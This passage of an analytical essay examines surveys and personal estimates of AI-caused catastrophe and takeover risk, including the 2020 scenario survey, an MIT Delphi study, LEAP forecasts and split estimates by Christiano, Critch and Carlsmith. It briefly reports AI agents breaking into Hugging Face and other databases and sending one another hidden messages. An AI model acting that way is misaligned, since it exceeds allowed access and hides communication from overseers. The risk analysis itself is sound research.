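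These four estimates vary widely with the outcome and the choice of respondents. The experts' catastrophe estimate is four times their extinction estimate, and the superforecasters' is more than five times theirs. The experts' estimates are about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Someone who overlooks the labels and compares an expert's catastrophe estimate with a superforecaster's extinction estimate will find a gap of more than thirty to one. Lower thresholds for catastrophe widen the range further. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study (a survey in repeated anonymous rounds), set the threshold at a million deaths or 100 billion US dollars in losses, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

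Four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI also varied widely within the tournament, from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

The two groups' forecasting records don't settle whose estimates to use. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-run questions that had resolved and found that neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Participants who had done well were no more or less worried about extinction than those who had done badly. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster had expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but systems reached that standard in July 2025.

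The experts were closer on that question, which is some reason to favour their estimates of how soon general agents will arrive. It is weaker evidence about whether those agents would kill anyone. Using both groups' figures and checking whether the covered share changes is safer than choosing one group's.

### Estimates that already allow for regulation

A low estimate may come from someone who thinks AI is safe, or from someone who thinks it is dangerous and expects governments to stop it. A reader commenting on Hanania made this point and said that low forecasts are therefore not a valid argument against regulation.

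Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 10 per cent without a narrow-only rule and 2 per cent with one, and that governments have a 40 per cent chance of adopting it (again, the numbers are invented). Her published estimate would be 6.8 per cent, which is 60 per cent of 10 plus 40 per cent of 2. Compared with a world that certainly has no such rule, the rule removes 8 of the 10 points, or 80 per cent of the risk. Compared with her published estimate, it removes only 4.8 of the 6.8 points, or about 71 per cent, because she has already counted part of the benefit.

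The baseline for judging a narrow-only rule should be an estimate that assumes no such rule. None of the AI Impacts extinction questions specifies whether to assume one, so the answers include an unknown allowance for regulation. They are therefore too low for a baseline, by an amount that depends on how likely respondents thought strong rules were.

### Converting between horizons

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk restated this as a chance of extinction by 2030. The summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) said "this decade", although the article itself had the wording right. Both versions kept the same probability but cut the period by more than half, since a decade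 from September 2026 ends in 2036.

Hubinger's estimate can be set beside the tournament's 3 per cent from AI experts, since both concern extinction. The tournament's horizon ran from 2022 to 2100, or 78 years, so we need a common end date, and 2036 is the natural choice. The usual method assumes that the danger is the same every year. If *p* is the probability over *T* years, then the probability over *t* years is

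1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*).

With *p* = 0.03, *T* = 78 and *t* = 10, this gives about 0.4 per cent for the ten years to 2036. Hubinger's figure is then about 25 times the experts', whereas the original figures, 10 and 3 per cent, differed by a factor of about three.

The size of the gap depends mostly on the assumption that every year is equally dangerous. An expert who expects general agents in the early 2030s, and thinks the first few years with them will be the most dangerous, might place half of her 3 per cent risk for the century before 2036. Her ten-year figure would then be 1.5 per cent, and the gap would shrink to a factor of seven. Whatever she assumes about timing, her ten-year figure can't exceed her 3 per cent for the century. Where nobody knows how a forecaster spreads the risk over time, it is better to report this upper limit than a converted figure.

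Extending an estimate from a short horizon to a long one is less reliable. The same formula turns Hubinger's 10 per cent by 2036 into 54 per cent by 2100, a figure he may not believe. If humanity gets through the arrival of powerful AI with its controls working, the yearly danger afterwards could be very small. His estimate implies only that the probability by 2100 is more than 10 per cent.

The formula can't make every estimate comparable. The general AI Impacts question has no end date, so there is no *T* to use. An estimate that assumes advanced AI arrives can't be given a date without a forecast of when it will arrive. Changing the horizon also can't reconcile estimates of different outcomes, such as extinction and the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity.

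The mix of causes can also depend on the time horizon. Existing AI tools can already help some attackers, whereas an AI takeover would require systems that may not exist for years. Misuse could therefore make up a larger share of the risk through 2030 than of the risk through 2100, even in a single forecaster's estimates.

### Why a total can't be split

Dividing the AI Impacts answer on loss of control by the answer to the general question does not give a usable estimate of the share of risk from misalignment. The 2023 answers give impossible shares of 120 per cent using the means (19.4 divided by 16.2) and 200 per cent using the medians. Even without the framing effect, the ratio would be a doubtful measure, since humans could also lose control passively.

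The surveys' ratings of concern don't show how much of the extinction risk comes from each cause either. In the 2024 round, Portfolio reports, 46 per cent of respondents thought that very powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, while about 70 per cent said the same of dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Respondents could be concerned about every scenario, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that misuse accounts for more of the probability of extinction. Grace and colleagues also note that respondents might call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't distinguish between these reasons.

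Van Erven's complaint that the survey questions name no mechanism therefore matters more here than it does for the surveys' own purpose. Probably the most common error with these figures is to fill that gap with one's own view of where the risk comes from and then cite the survey for the result. The share of risk from a given source has to come from people who answered a question about sources, or from individuals who publish their estimates in parts, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It also has to cover the same outcome as the total it divides, over roughly the same period.

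## Surveys that ask where the risk comes from

Very few surveys have asked people to divide the risk from AI among its causes. The one that did so most cleanly dates from August 2020, when Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. Martin's 20 per cent for "Other" scenarios almost certainly comes from this survey, so that figure also dates from 2020. Later surveys have reached more people, but they didn't ask the question in a way that gives each cause a share of the risk.

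### Five scenarios from 2020

Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios was the cause.

- Superintelligence: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
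- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- War: people fight a war that AI developments have made worse, and there would have been no catastrophe without those developments.
- Misuse: one or more actors deliberately misuse AI and cause the catastrophe.

Respondents could also put probability on "other scenarios".

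Respondents assume that a catastrophe has already happened, so they can answer on the same scale whether they put the total risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Clarke and his colleagues also wrote the descriptions to limit double counting. For example, they told respondents to exclude from "misuse" any catastrophe that resulted from a war caused by AI.

As a group, the researchers did not favour any one of the five scenarios. The median for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the mean was between 15 and 18 per cent. For "other", the median was 20 per cent and the mean was 25 per cent.

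Individual respondents had strong views. Nearly two thirds gave 10 per cent or less to at least three of the scenarios, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 per cent for the superintelligence scenario, and spanned 31 percentage points for some options.

Clarke's team suggested judging the size of this disagreement by comparing it with total polarisation, where six equal camps are each certain of a different option. Answers would then differ from the mean by about 28 points on average. The actual average difference was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the option, so the surveyed researchers were roughly a third to two thirds of the way to total polarisation.

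Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

### Adding up the takeover scenarios

The medians add up to only 70 to 82.5 per cent, since five are between 10 and 12.5 and one is 20. A few very high answers raise an option's mean without changing its median.

The first three scenarios are all takeovers by AI systems, so their combined share affects how much risk a narrow-only rule could remove. When Clarke's team added up each respondent's answers for these three scenarios, the median total was 50 per cent. Adding the three medians instead gives 30 to 37.5 per cent, which would suggest that takeover makes up only about a third of the risk. Anyone who wants a combined figure has to combine each person's answers before taking the median.

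The table shows three ways to calculate the takeover share. The rows based on medians or means first rescale them to total 100 across all options, and the median row treats the five medians as equal.

| Starting figures | Takeover share with "other" kept in | Takeover share with "other" set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Medians, rescaled | 43–45% | 60% |
| Means, rescaled | 45–48% | 58–63% |
| Figures from a later post | 49% | 65% |

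A narrow-only rule would therefore cover about 45 to 50 per cent of the risk if "other" stays in the total and about 60 to 65 per cent if it doesn't.

The last row comes from a follow-up post about takeover scenarios, which used a preprint of the full results. The post gives means of 16, 16 and 18 per cent for the three takeover scenarios, 49 per cent for the three together, and 26 per cent for war and misuse together. The 26 per cent figure doesn't fit the means Clarke's team had published. Each of the five scenarios had a mean of at least 15 per cent, so war and misuse should come to at least 30.

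The 26 per cent for war and misuse looks like a remainder, since it is exactly what is left of 100 after subtracting 49 for takeover and 25 for "other". The published means add up to at least 105, possibly because some respondents entered numbers that didn't total 100. The discrepancy changes the takeover share by only a few points, but the share for war and misuse could be anywhere from 26 to about 32 per cent.

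Whether to keep "other" in the total matters more. Leaving it out assumes that the unnamed scenarios divide between takeover and everything else in the same proportion as the named ones. There is a little evidence on this, because some respondents described what they had in mind. The follow-up post reports that at least a few of these descriptions were variations on the three takeover stories, and concludes that takeover, including those variations, accounted for between 50 and 75 per cent of the total, probably closer to 50.

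Respondents had no option for accidents, so anyone worried about an accidental power grid collapse had to choose "other". It seems safest to leave "other" as a separate, unsorted category and to treat 60 to 65 per cent as an estimate that assumes the unknown scenarios resemble the known ones.

The easy-to-measure scenario is also hard to classify. In it, AI systems run companies and police forces and do well on the metrics their owners chose, while humans lose influence over years. Some people would call this misalignment because the systems pursue goals that nobody really wanted, and others would call it structural because competition pushes everyone to deploy them. If it counts as structural, misalignment falls from 50 points to 32. A ban on general agents would apply either way, since the follow-up post describes all three scenarios as takeovers by highly agentic, generally capable systems.

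A subtler problem with averaging shares is that it gives every respondent the same weight, however much risk they see. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent and attributes four fifths of it to takeover, while another puts it at 2 per cent and attributes only one fifth to takeover (the numbers are invented). Their average takeover share is 50 per cent. Averaging their probabilities first gives a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe, of which takeover makes up 16.2 points, or 77 per cent.

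Both methods are valid, but they answer different questions. The second describes the risk in the group's pooled forecast, and it is the one to use with a mean total. If the people who fear AI most also tend to fear takeover most, which seems likely, the 2020 figures understate the takeover share of the pooled risk.

The researchers answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and 69 per cent said they had already lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Most of the sample came from organisations that exist to study these risks. The survey is still the best direct evidence on each scenario's share of the risk, but there is little such evidence.

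### Twenty-four overlapping risks

Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran a much larger survey between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study. After each round, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

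The list of 24 risks came from a review that condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. According to the wording MIT FutureTech published, an expert was supposed to use the most severe kind of harm if a risk could cause several.

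Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for the top level at US$10 billion, but raised it to US$100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than US$10 billion every year. The top level also includes harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, such as a total surveillance state or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for seven of the risks.

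| Risk | No new mitigations (95% interval) | With "pragmatic" mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Governance failure | about 14% | 5–10% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

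The 17 per cent for misalignment is the 9 per cent that remained with mitigations plus the eight points they removed.

The figure of 21.5 per cent is the average probability that the experts gave to the Catastrophic level, not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, wrongly describes its bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". Each expert spread points over all five levels instead of choosing one.

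The column without new mitigations comes closer than most surveys to the baseline needed to judge a narrow-only rule, because the experts had to assume that organisations and governments would carry on as they were. The other column is less useful here. It assumes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. Most people wouldn't call a worldwide ban on general agents pragmatic, so the fall in misalignment from 17 to 9 per cent doesn't measure what such a ban could do.

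### Why the 24 risks can't be turned into shares

Dividing each of the 24 probabilities by their sum would not give each risk's share of the total. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least 10 per cent and the other six more than 5, so the sum is at least 18 × 10 + 6 × 5 = 210 per cent. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so the experts must have counted many of the same catastrophes under several headings.

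The definitions make this almost certain. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure, so it spans three of the four sources used here. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, which belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

"Competitive dynamics" overlaps in a different way. The study's official page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Such a race would cause a catastrophe only indirectly, through a misaligned agent, a weapon or a malfunction, and each of those has its own entry.

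Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens, and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent, that chance would be more than 90 per cent, a figure hardly anyone believes.

We can still work out limits. If we treat the averages as one forecaster's numbers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 21.5 per cent, the largest single figure, and 100 per cent. Misalignment is involved in 17 percentage points of that chance, so its share of the total could be anywhere from 17 to 79 per cent. The study's results don't let us narrow that range.

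Dividing misalignment's figure by the sum of all 24, which is at least 210, would give it a share of no more than 8 per cent, but that result depends mostly on how the list divides up the risks. The figures all lie between about 5 and 21.5 per cent, so a group's share depends heavily on how many entries it has. The list has six entries for socioeconomic and environmental harm, three for malicious use and one for misalignment.

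Suppose a different team had used four categories and experts gave each 15 per cent (an invented figure), so that each made up a quarter of the total. If the team then split misuse into pathogens, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and experts gave each of those 12 per cent, misuse would rise to 36 points out of 81, or 44 per cent, without anyone becoming more worried about it. One overview that Chin reviews has only three broad pathways to catastrophe, including misalignment, so normalising answers to that list would tend to give misalignment about a third of the total.

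The 2020 survey has a milder version of the same weakness. Three of its five named scenarios were takeovers, so a respondent with no opinion who split the probability evenly would have put 60 per cent on takeover, or 50 per cent with "other" as a sixth option. Those are almost exactly the survey's results. Individual respondents clearly didn't split evenly, but when people disagree this much, their average tends to end up near an even split, and the organisers' choice of scenarios determined what that split would be.

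The Delphi results allow a rough comparison between two risks that overlap little. Over five years and at a fairly low threshold of harm, the experts thought a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was about as likely as one from misalignment, at 21 per cent against 17 per cent. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15 to 27.5 per cent, so the order could easily be reversed. Different people also rated the two risks, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks and 125 for misalignment.

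The experts' comments on misalignment differed widely. Some thought current kinds of AI can't have goals of their own, while others expected that any harm from misalignment would be catastrophic and fast. The average of 17 per cent lies between those positions and may not match any expert's view.

### Pathways to a smaller disaster

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Some questions were about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, under slow and under rapid AI progress. Another was about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by the end of 2050.

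The median expert gave the smaller event a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. The forecasters most often expected it to come about through cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

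These findings seem at first to weaken the case for a narrow-only rule. None of the leading pathways is a takeover by misaligned agents, and targeting systems and the software that runs power grids or railways can be entirely narrow.

But the ranking mostly reflects the threshold of fifty deaths. That is about the toll of one bad train crash, and infrastructure failures are far more common than the collapse of a civilisation. Forecasters asked for the most likely route to an event of that size will naturally name common failures, even if they think nearly all the risk of a catastrophe comes from elsewhere. The ranking also records how commonly forecasters expected each pathway, which isn't a probability and can't be converted into a share of the risk.

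Some of the pathways also don't specify the type of system. A month after the survey closed, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was at least a cyberattack. A forecaster who named cyberattacks might have been thinking of criminals with a narrow hacking tool or of agents acting by themselves.

The LEAP forecasts are more useful as a check on the Delphi figures. Both groups of forecasters thought that if the smaller event happened, there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031. For the median expert, this implies a probability of about 16 per cent (62 × 0.25). The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030 at 21.5 per cent, with a threshold of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars. They therefore gave a higher probability to a far worse outcome from one category than the LEAP experts gave to a smaller one from any AI cause.

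Part of the gap could come from the Delphi study's broader definition of catastrophe, which includes the collapse of democracy even if nobody dies. The comparison also uses means for Delphi and medians for LEAP, and medians usually run lower. Saeri and colleagues add that their experts aren't trained forecasters, that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than others, and that each person rated the risks in their own specialism, which they may worry about most. The Delphi percentages are therefore unreliable as totals, whether or not the comparisons between them hold.

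### What safety leaders want more work on

The February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety has also attracted attention for what it seems to imply about the causes of the risk. The organisers of a summit on existential risk sent it to their invitees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent.

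The question doesn't mention AI, so the total includes other dangers. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put less than 10 per cent on extinction itself and the rest of their probability on disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The respondents mostly work on AI risk, and their total for AI alone would be a little lower.

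The organisers didn't ask how the total divides by cause, but they did ask whether people working on existential risk should direct more or less effort to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents most favoured more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and set up, for instance, a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, so respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on it.

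The question was about where to put additional effort, which depends on how much other people are already doing and how much difference more work would make, as well as on how likely the danger is. So the answers don't show that safety leaders now consider a human coup likelier than an AI takeover.

Suppose a respondent gives misaligned takeover a 12 per cent chance and human takeover a 4 per cent chance, and believes ten times as many people work on misaligned takeover (these numbers are invented). She could sensibly ask for more work on human takeover. One respondent said their answers were mainly about neglect. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, a reason unrelated to how dangerous it is.

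The Delphi study shows the same gap between priorities and estimates. Each of the 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in those choices but twentieth when specialists rated how severe the harm would be.

The responses to the summit survey also depended on when people expected advanced AI. Those who thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misalignment, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less, perhaps because they thought researchers would have time to solve the problem. The average of −0.14 therefore combines two opposite views. Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. One commenter guessed that some attendees voted for more of everything because they wanted every field to grow, while others assumed a fixed budget, where more work on one problem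 means less on another.

The same commenter's more serious objection was that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they already shared a particular set of ideas. The event's reading list also included widely read memos by prominent figures arguing for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. Polling those guests and announcing that leaders of the field agree would then mostly amplify a view that was already common among them.

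One of the organisers accepted that the guests leaned towards one school of thought, but thought the effect was small. The organiser replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos, and that the memos that later became prominent did so because attendees had voted for them. Another commenter doubted that the survey had good representation of the sharpest critics of the consensus from several groups, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of those groups were there in decent numbers.

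If safety leaders really have become more worried about human takeover, that would affect the share of risk covered by a narrow-only rule less than it seems. Coups, like takeovers by misaligned agents, fall mainly under general agents, so most of the probability would move from the misalignment row to the misuse row but stay in the general-agents column.

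## Individual estimates that come in parts

Some individuals have divided their own estimates by cause. Many more have published a figure for one cause only, or a total with no explanation. Their estimates take three forms:

- A split estimate divides one person's total among several causes.
- A single-source estimate covers one cause, such as takeover by misaligned AI, and leaves out the rest.
- A bare total gives the probability of catastrophe from any cause.

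Only a split estimate gives a source share, because one person has judged the parts and the whole together, usually for the same outcome and period. Dividing one person's part by another person's total is meaningless. Joe Carlsmith first put the risk from power-seeking AI at 5 per cent, and Paul Christiano's total for all causes is 46 per cent. The ratio is 11 per cent, which shows only that Christiano was more worried than Carlsmith. Christiano himself attributes nearly half of his total to takeover.

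In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington presents a 2026 tool for making split estimates. Users assign their own probabilities to a tree of routes to catastrophe. The second post in the series explains that the routes at each level are mutually exclusive, and that each has a chance of happening and a chance of leading to doom if it happens. Multiplying the two gives the risk from that route, and these risks add up to the total. Most published split estimates don't divide the risk this neatly.

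### Christiano's figures

Christiano, who then ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center, published his figures in April 2023. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and he thought the answer depended on which version of the question they meant. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces his figures, which cover two outcomes.

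| Outcome within 10 years of powerful AI | AI takeover | Other causes | Total | Takeover share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 22% | 24% | 46% | 48% |
| Most humans die | 11% | 9% | 20% | 55% |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 22 per cent for takeover consists of 15 points for systems that humans build and seven for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. Of the 24 points for other causes, nine are for outcomes in which most people die for reasons such as a more destructive war or terrorism, and 15 are for failures that leave most people alive, such as a permanent dictatorship, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, or humanity "driving ourselves crazy".

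Takeover's share is larger for the second outcome because Christiano thinks takeovers are deadlier than the other failures. Half of his takeover probability (11 points of 22) involves the death of most people, compared with nine points of 24, or 38 per cent, for everything else. Anyone who quotes a share from these figures therefore has to say which outcome it refers to. (The 11 points count only deaths within ten years and the 22 has no such limit, but Christiano told a commenter that almost all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years.)

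A reader commenting on Young pointed out that a dictatorship might last a thousand years and then end, leaving humanity's future neither good nor irreversibly ruined. Broadening the outcome to include such cases would move the share the other way, because it would increase the risk from human power without changing the takeover figure.

Christiano asked readers not to treat the numbers as precise. He said they had about half a significant figure, and that he might give 33 per cent on one day and 66 on another. Only the 15 per cent was closely related to his work. Changing all the parts in proportion leaves their shares the same, but an error in one part can change the shares a lot. Takeover's share of the total would fall from 48 to 31 per cent if the other causes were twice as likely as he estimated, and rise to 65 per cent if they were half as likely.

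His figures also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. He told a commenter that if nobody made any effort, the chance of a takeover by systems that humans build would be about 50 per cent instead of 15. The remaining 31 points can arise only if that first takeover doesn't happen, so they should shrink proportionally to about 18. Takeover would then account for about 54 of the 68 points, or 79 per cent. Christiano warned that "no effort" is hard to define, because there is no sharp line between voluntary measures and regulation. In a world with ordinary precautions but no ban on general agents, takeover's share of his total probably lies between 48 and 79 per cent, nearer the lower figure.

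### Other people's splits

A commenter replying to Christiano's post gave takeover a much larger share of the risk. The commenter set aside 33 per cent for outcomes that wouldn't fit any category, then assigned a tenth of the remaining 67 points, about seven, to catastrophic misuse, such as AI-designed weapons. The other 60 points were split by whether "solve alignment" or "take over the world" would happen first, with a 60 per cent chance for alignment and 40 per cent for takeover. That gives 24 per cent for takeover and 31 per cent for doom including misuse, so takeover makes up 78 per cent of the identified risk. The commenter attributed the difference from Christiano to being more sceptical about catastrophes without a takeover, since the world seemed robust against extinction. If the whole unsorted third turned out badly for some reason other than takeover, takeover's share would fall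 to about 38 per cent.

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, puts the total risk of human extinction at 85 per cent. Of this, 35 points come from humanity losing control of one of the first AGI systems. In the other 50, humanity survives that stage and then gradually hands the economy to machines, until pollution, resource depletion or war kills everyone by about 2050. Critch expects this to happen because 1 to 10 per cent of people would accept it, some out of greed or short-sightedness and others because they welcome machines as humanity's successors. Solving alignment would not prevent it, because the machines could be perfectly obedient to such people. He later confirmed that the two parts don't overlap, and that he would count an economy without humans as loss of control if a loss of control had caused it.

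Takeover therefore makes up 41 per cent of Critch's risk estimate, but both parts of the estimate begin with AGI. By his account, a world that never built general agents would avoid all 85 points. Using his takeover share as the share of risk a narrow-only rule would cover would understate the coverage by more than half. He describes the estimate as a forecast that people can change. He also gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before the end of 2029, so his figures depend on very short timelines.

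In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander starts from a "point of no return" after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given current efforts on safety, he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs past this point will want to do so. With only ordinary commercial incentives for safety, he would say 50 per cent. If the AIs don't want to eliminate humanity, he sees a 30 per cent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. Applied to the remaining 80 per cent, this adds 24 points, for a total risk of 44 per cent. Hostile AIs account for 20 of those 44 points, or 45 per cent of the total.

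The 24 points include AIs that are only partly misaligned, AIs that serve a regime with abhorrent values, and a bioweapon or nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. The partly misaligned AIs count as misalignment, so Alexander's numbers put misalignment at 45 per cent or more. He also thinks that most successful coups would probably turn out tolerably, since a dictator in a world of plenty would have little reason to be cruel. Someone who counts every permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe would get a higher total and a lower share for misalignment from the same coup probabilities.

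Other people put most of the risk on something besides takeover. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, gave only 2.6 per cent to misaligned AI killing or disempowering humanity. The figure is the product of five chances:

- Someone builds superintelligent agents (90 per cent).
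- Current training methods don't make them safe (30 per cent).
- Better methods don't either (30 per cent).
- Near misses don't lead people to shut them down (40 per cent).
- The agents are able to kill or disempower everyone (80 per cent).

The same reviewer gave about 8 per cent to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. Takeover therefore makes up about a quarter of the total.

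In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, another participant put the chance of something like it, or of extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, at about 40 per cent. The same participant gave direct takeover by scheming AI a 10 per cent chance, after allowing for methods of controlling such systems. The 40 per cent probably includes some outcomes that the other estimates would exclude, because a country can lose its democracy and later recover it.

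| Estimate | Takeover or hostile AI | Everything else | Total | Takeover share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, irreversible failure | 22% | 24% | 46% | 48% |
| Christiano, most humans die | 11% | 9% | 20% | 55% |
| Reply to Christiano | 24% | 7% | 31% | 78% |
| Critch | 35% | 50% | 85% | 41% |
| Alexander | 20% | 24% | 44% | 45% |
| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares | 2.6% | 8% | 10.6% | 25% |
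| Participant on disempowerment | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% |

In these estimates, the people who fear AI most don't attribute the largest share of the risk to takeover, although that seemed likely when averaging the 2020 survey. Critch has by far the highest total and attributes 41 per cent of it to takeover, while the largest takeover share, 78 per cent, comes from someone with a total of 31 per cent. But six people who chose to publish their numbers are too few to settle the matter, and they estimated the risk of different outcomes.

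### Carlsmith and other estimates of takeover alone

Carlsmith wrote his 2021 report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but the estimates in it are his own. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. His argument that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 has six premises, and he gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

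| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
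| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 per cent, and he raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. His argument covers only agents, because a system that doesn't plan can't seek power. Nearly all of the 5 per cent depends on general agents, because taking control from all of humanity requires competence at a great many things. His definition is slightly wider, since it also includes agents that excel at only some powerful tasks. The estimate excludes the risk from a terrorist using a biological design tool or a president with obedient AI soldiers, so it can't be used to judge how important misalignment is compared with either of them.

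One critic objected that 5 per cent implies 95 per cent confidence that no such catastrophe will happen. He suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which dividing almost any conclusion into enough uncertain steps makes it look unlikely. Carlsmith replied that leaving an argument whole can hide how many things have to be true for it to work, and he added a version with fewer premises. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that break one of the premises, as when someone deploys a dangerous system by mistake. An estimate built from a chain of premises leaves out such scenarios unless its author adds them back, so it tends to be too low for misalignment. Carlsmith's range was 0.1 to 40 per cent.

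Estimates built this way can also change quickly. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, worked through a series of claims about misaligned AI. About a year later, the sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gave a figure about six times as high. One reason was a loss of confidence that intelligence leads to moral goodness. Another, which the sequel calls fairly weak evidence, was that AI systems had broken into outside databases and sent one another hidden messages while admitting that this was wrong. If someone made the same revision while keeping all other AI risks at 8 per cent (an invented figure), misalignment's share of the total risk would rise from 26 to 69 per cent.

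Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in 2026 that he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent. The estimate isn't conditional on AGI arriving, so it already includes his uncertainty about when it will. He said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that about half of all living people would die, on average, and that the chance of extinction within 300 years would be about 25 per cent. Multiplying 35 per cent by 25 per cent gives a chance of roughly 9 per cent that a takeover happens in the next decade and leads to extinction within 300 years. Quoting the 35 per cent as an extinction estimate would therefore overstate that risk about fourfold.

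Redwood Research defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and excludes AIs that another group of humans controls. Shlegeris's 35 per cent is therefore also a single-source estimate. He said takeover is the main reason he expects massive loss of life in the next decade, which suggests that takeover makes up more than half of his risk of mass death. We can infer little from this about his view of dictatorship, which most people might survive.

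### Adding human misuse and coups

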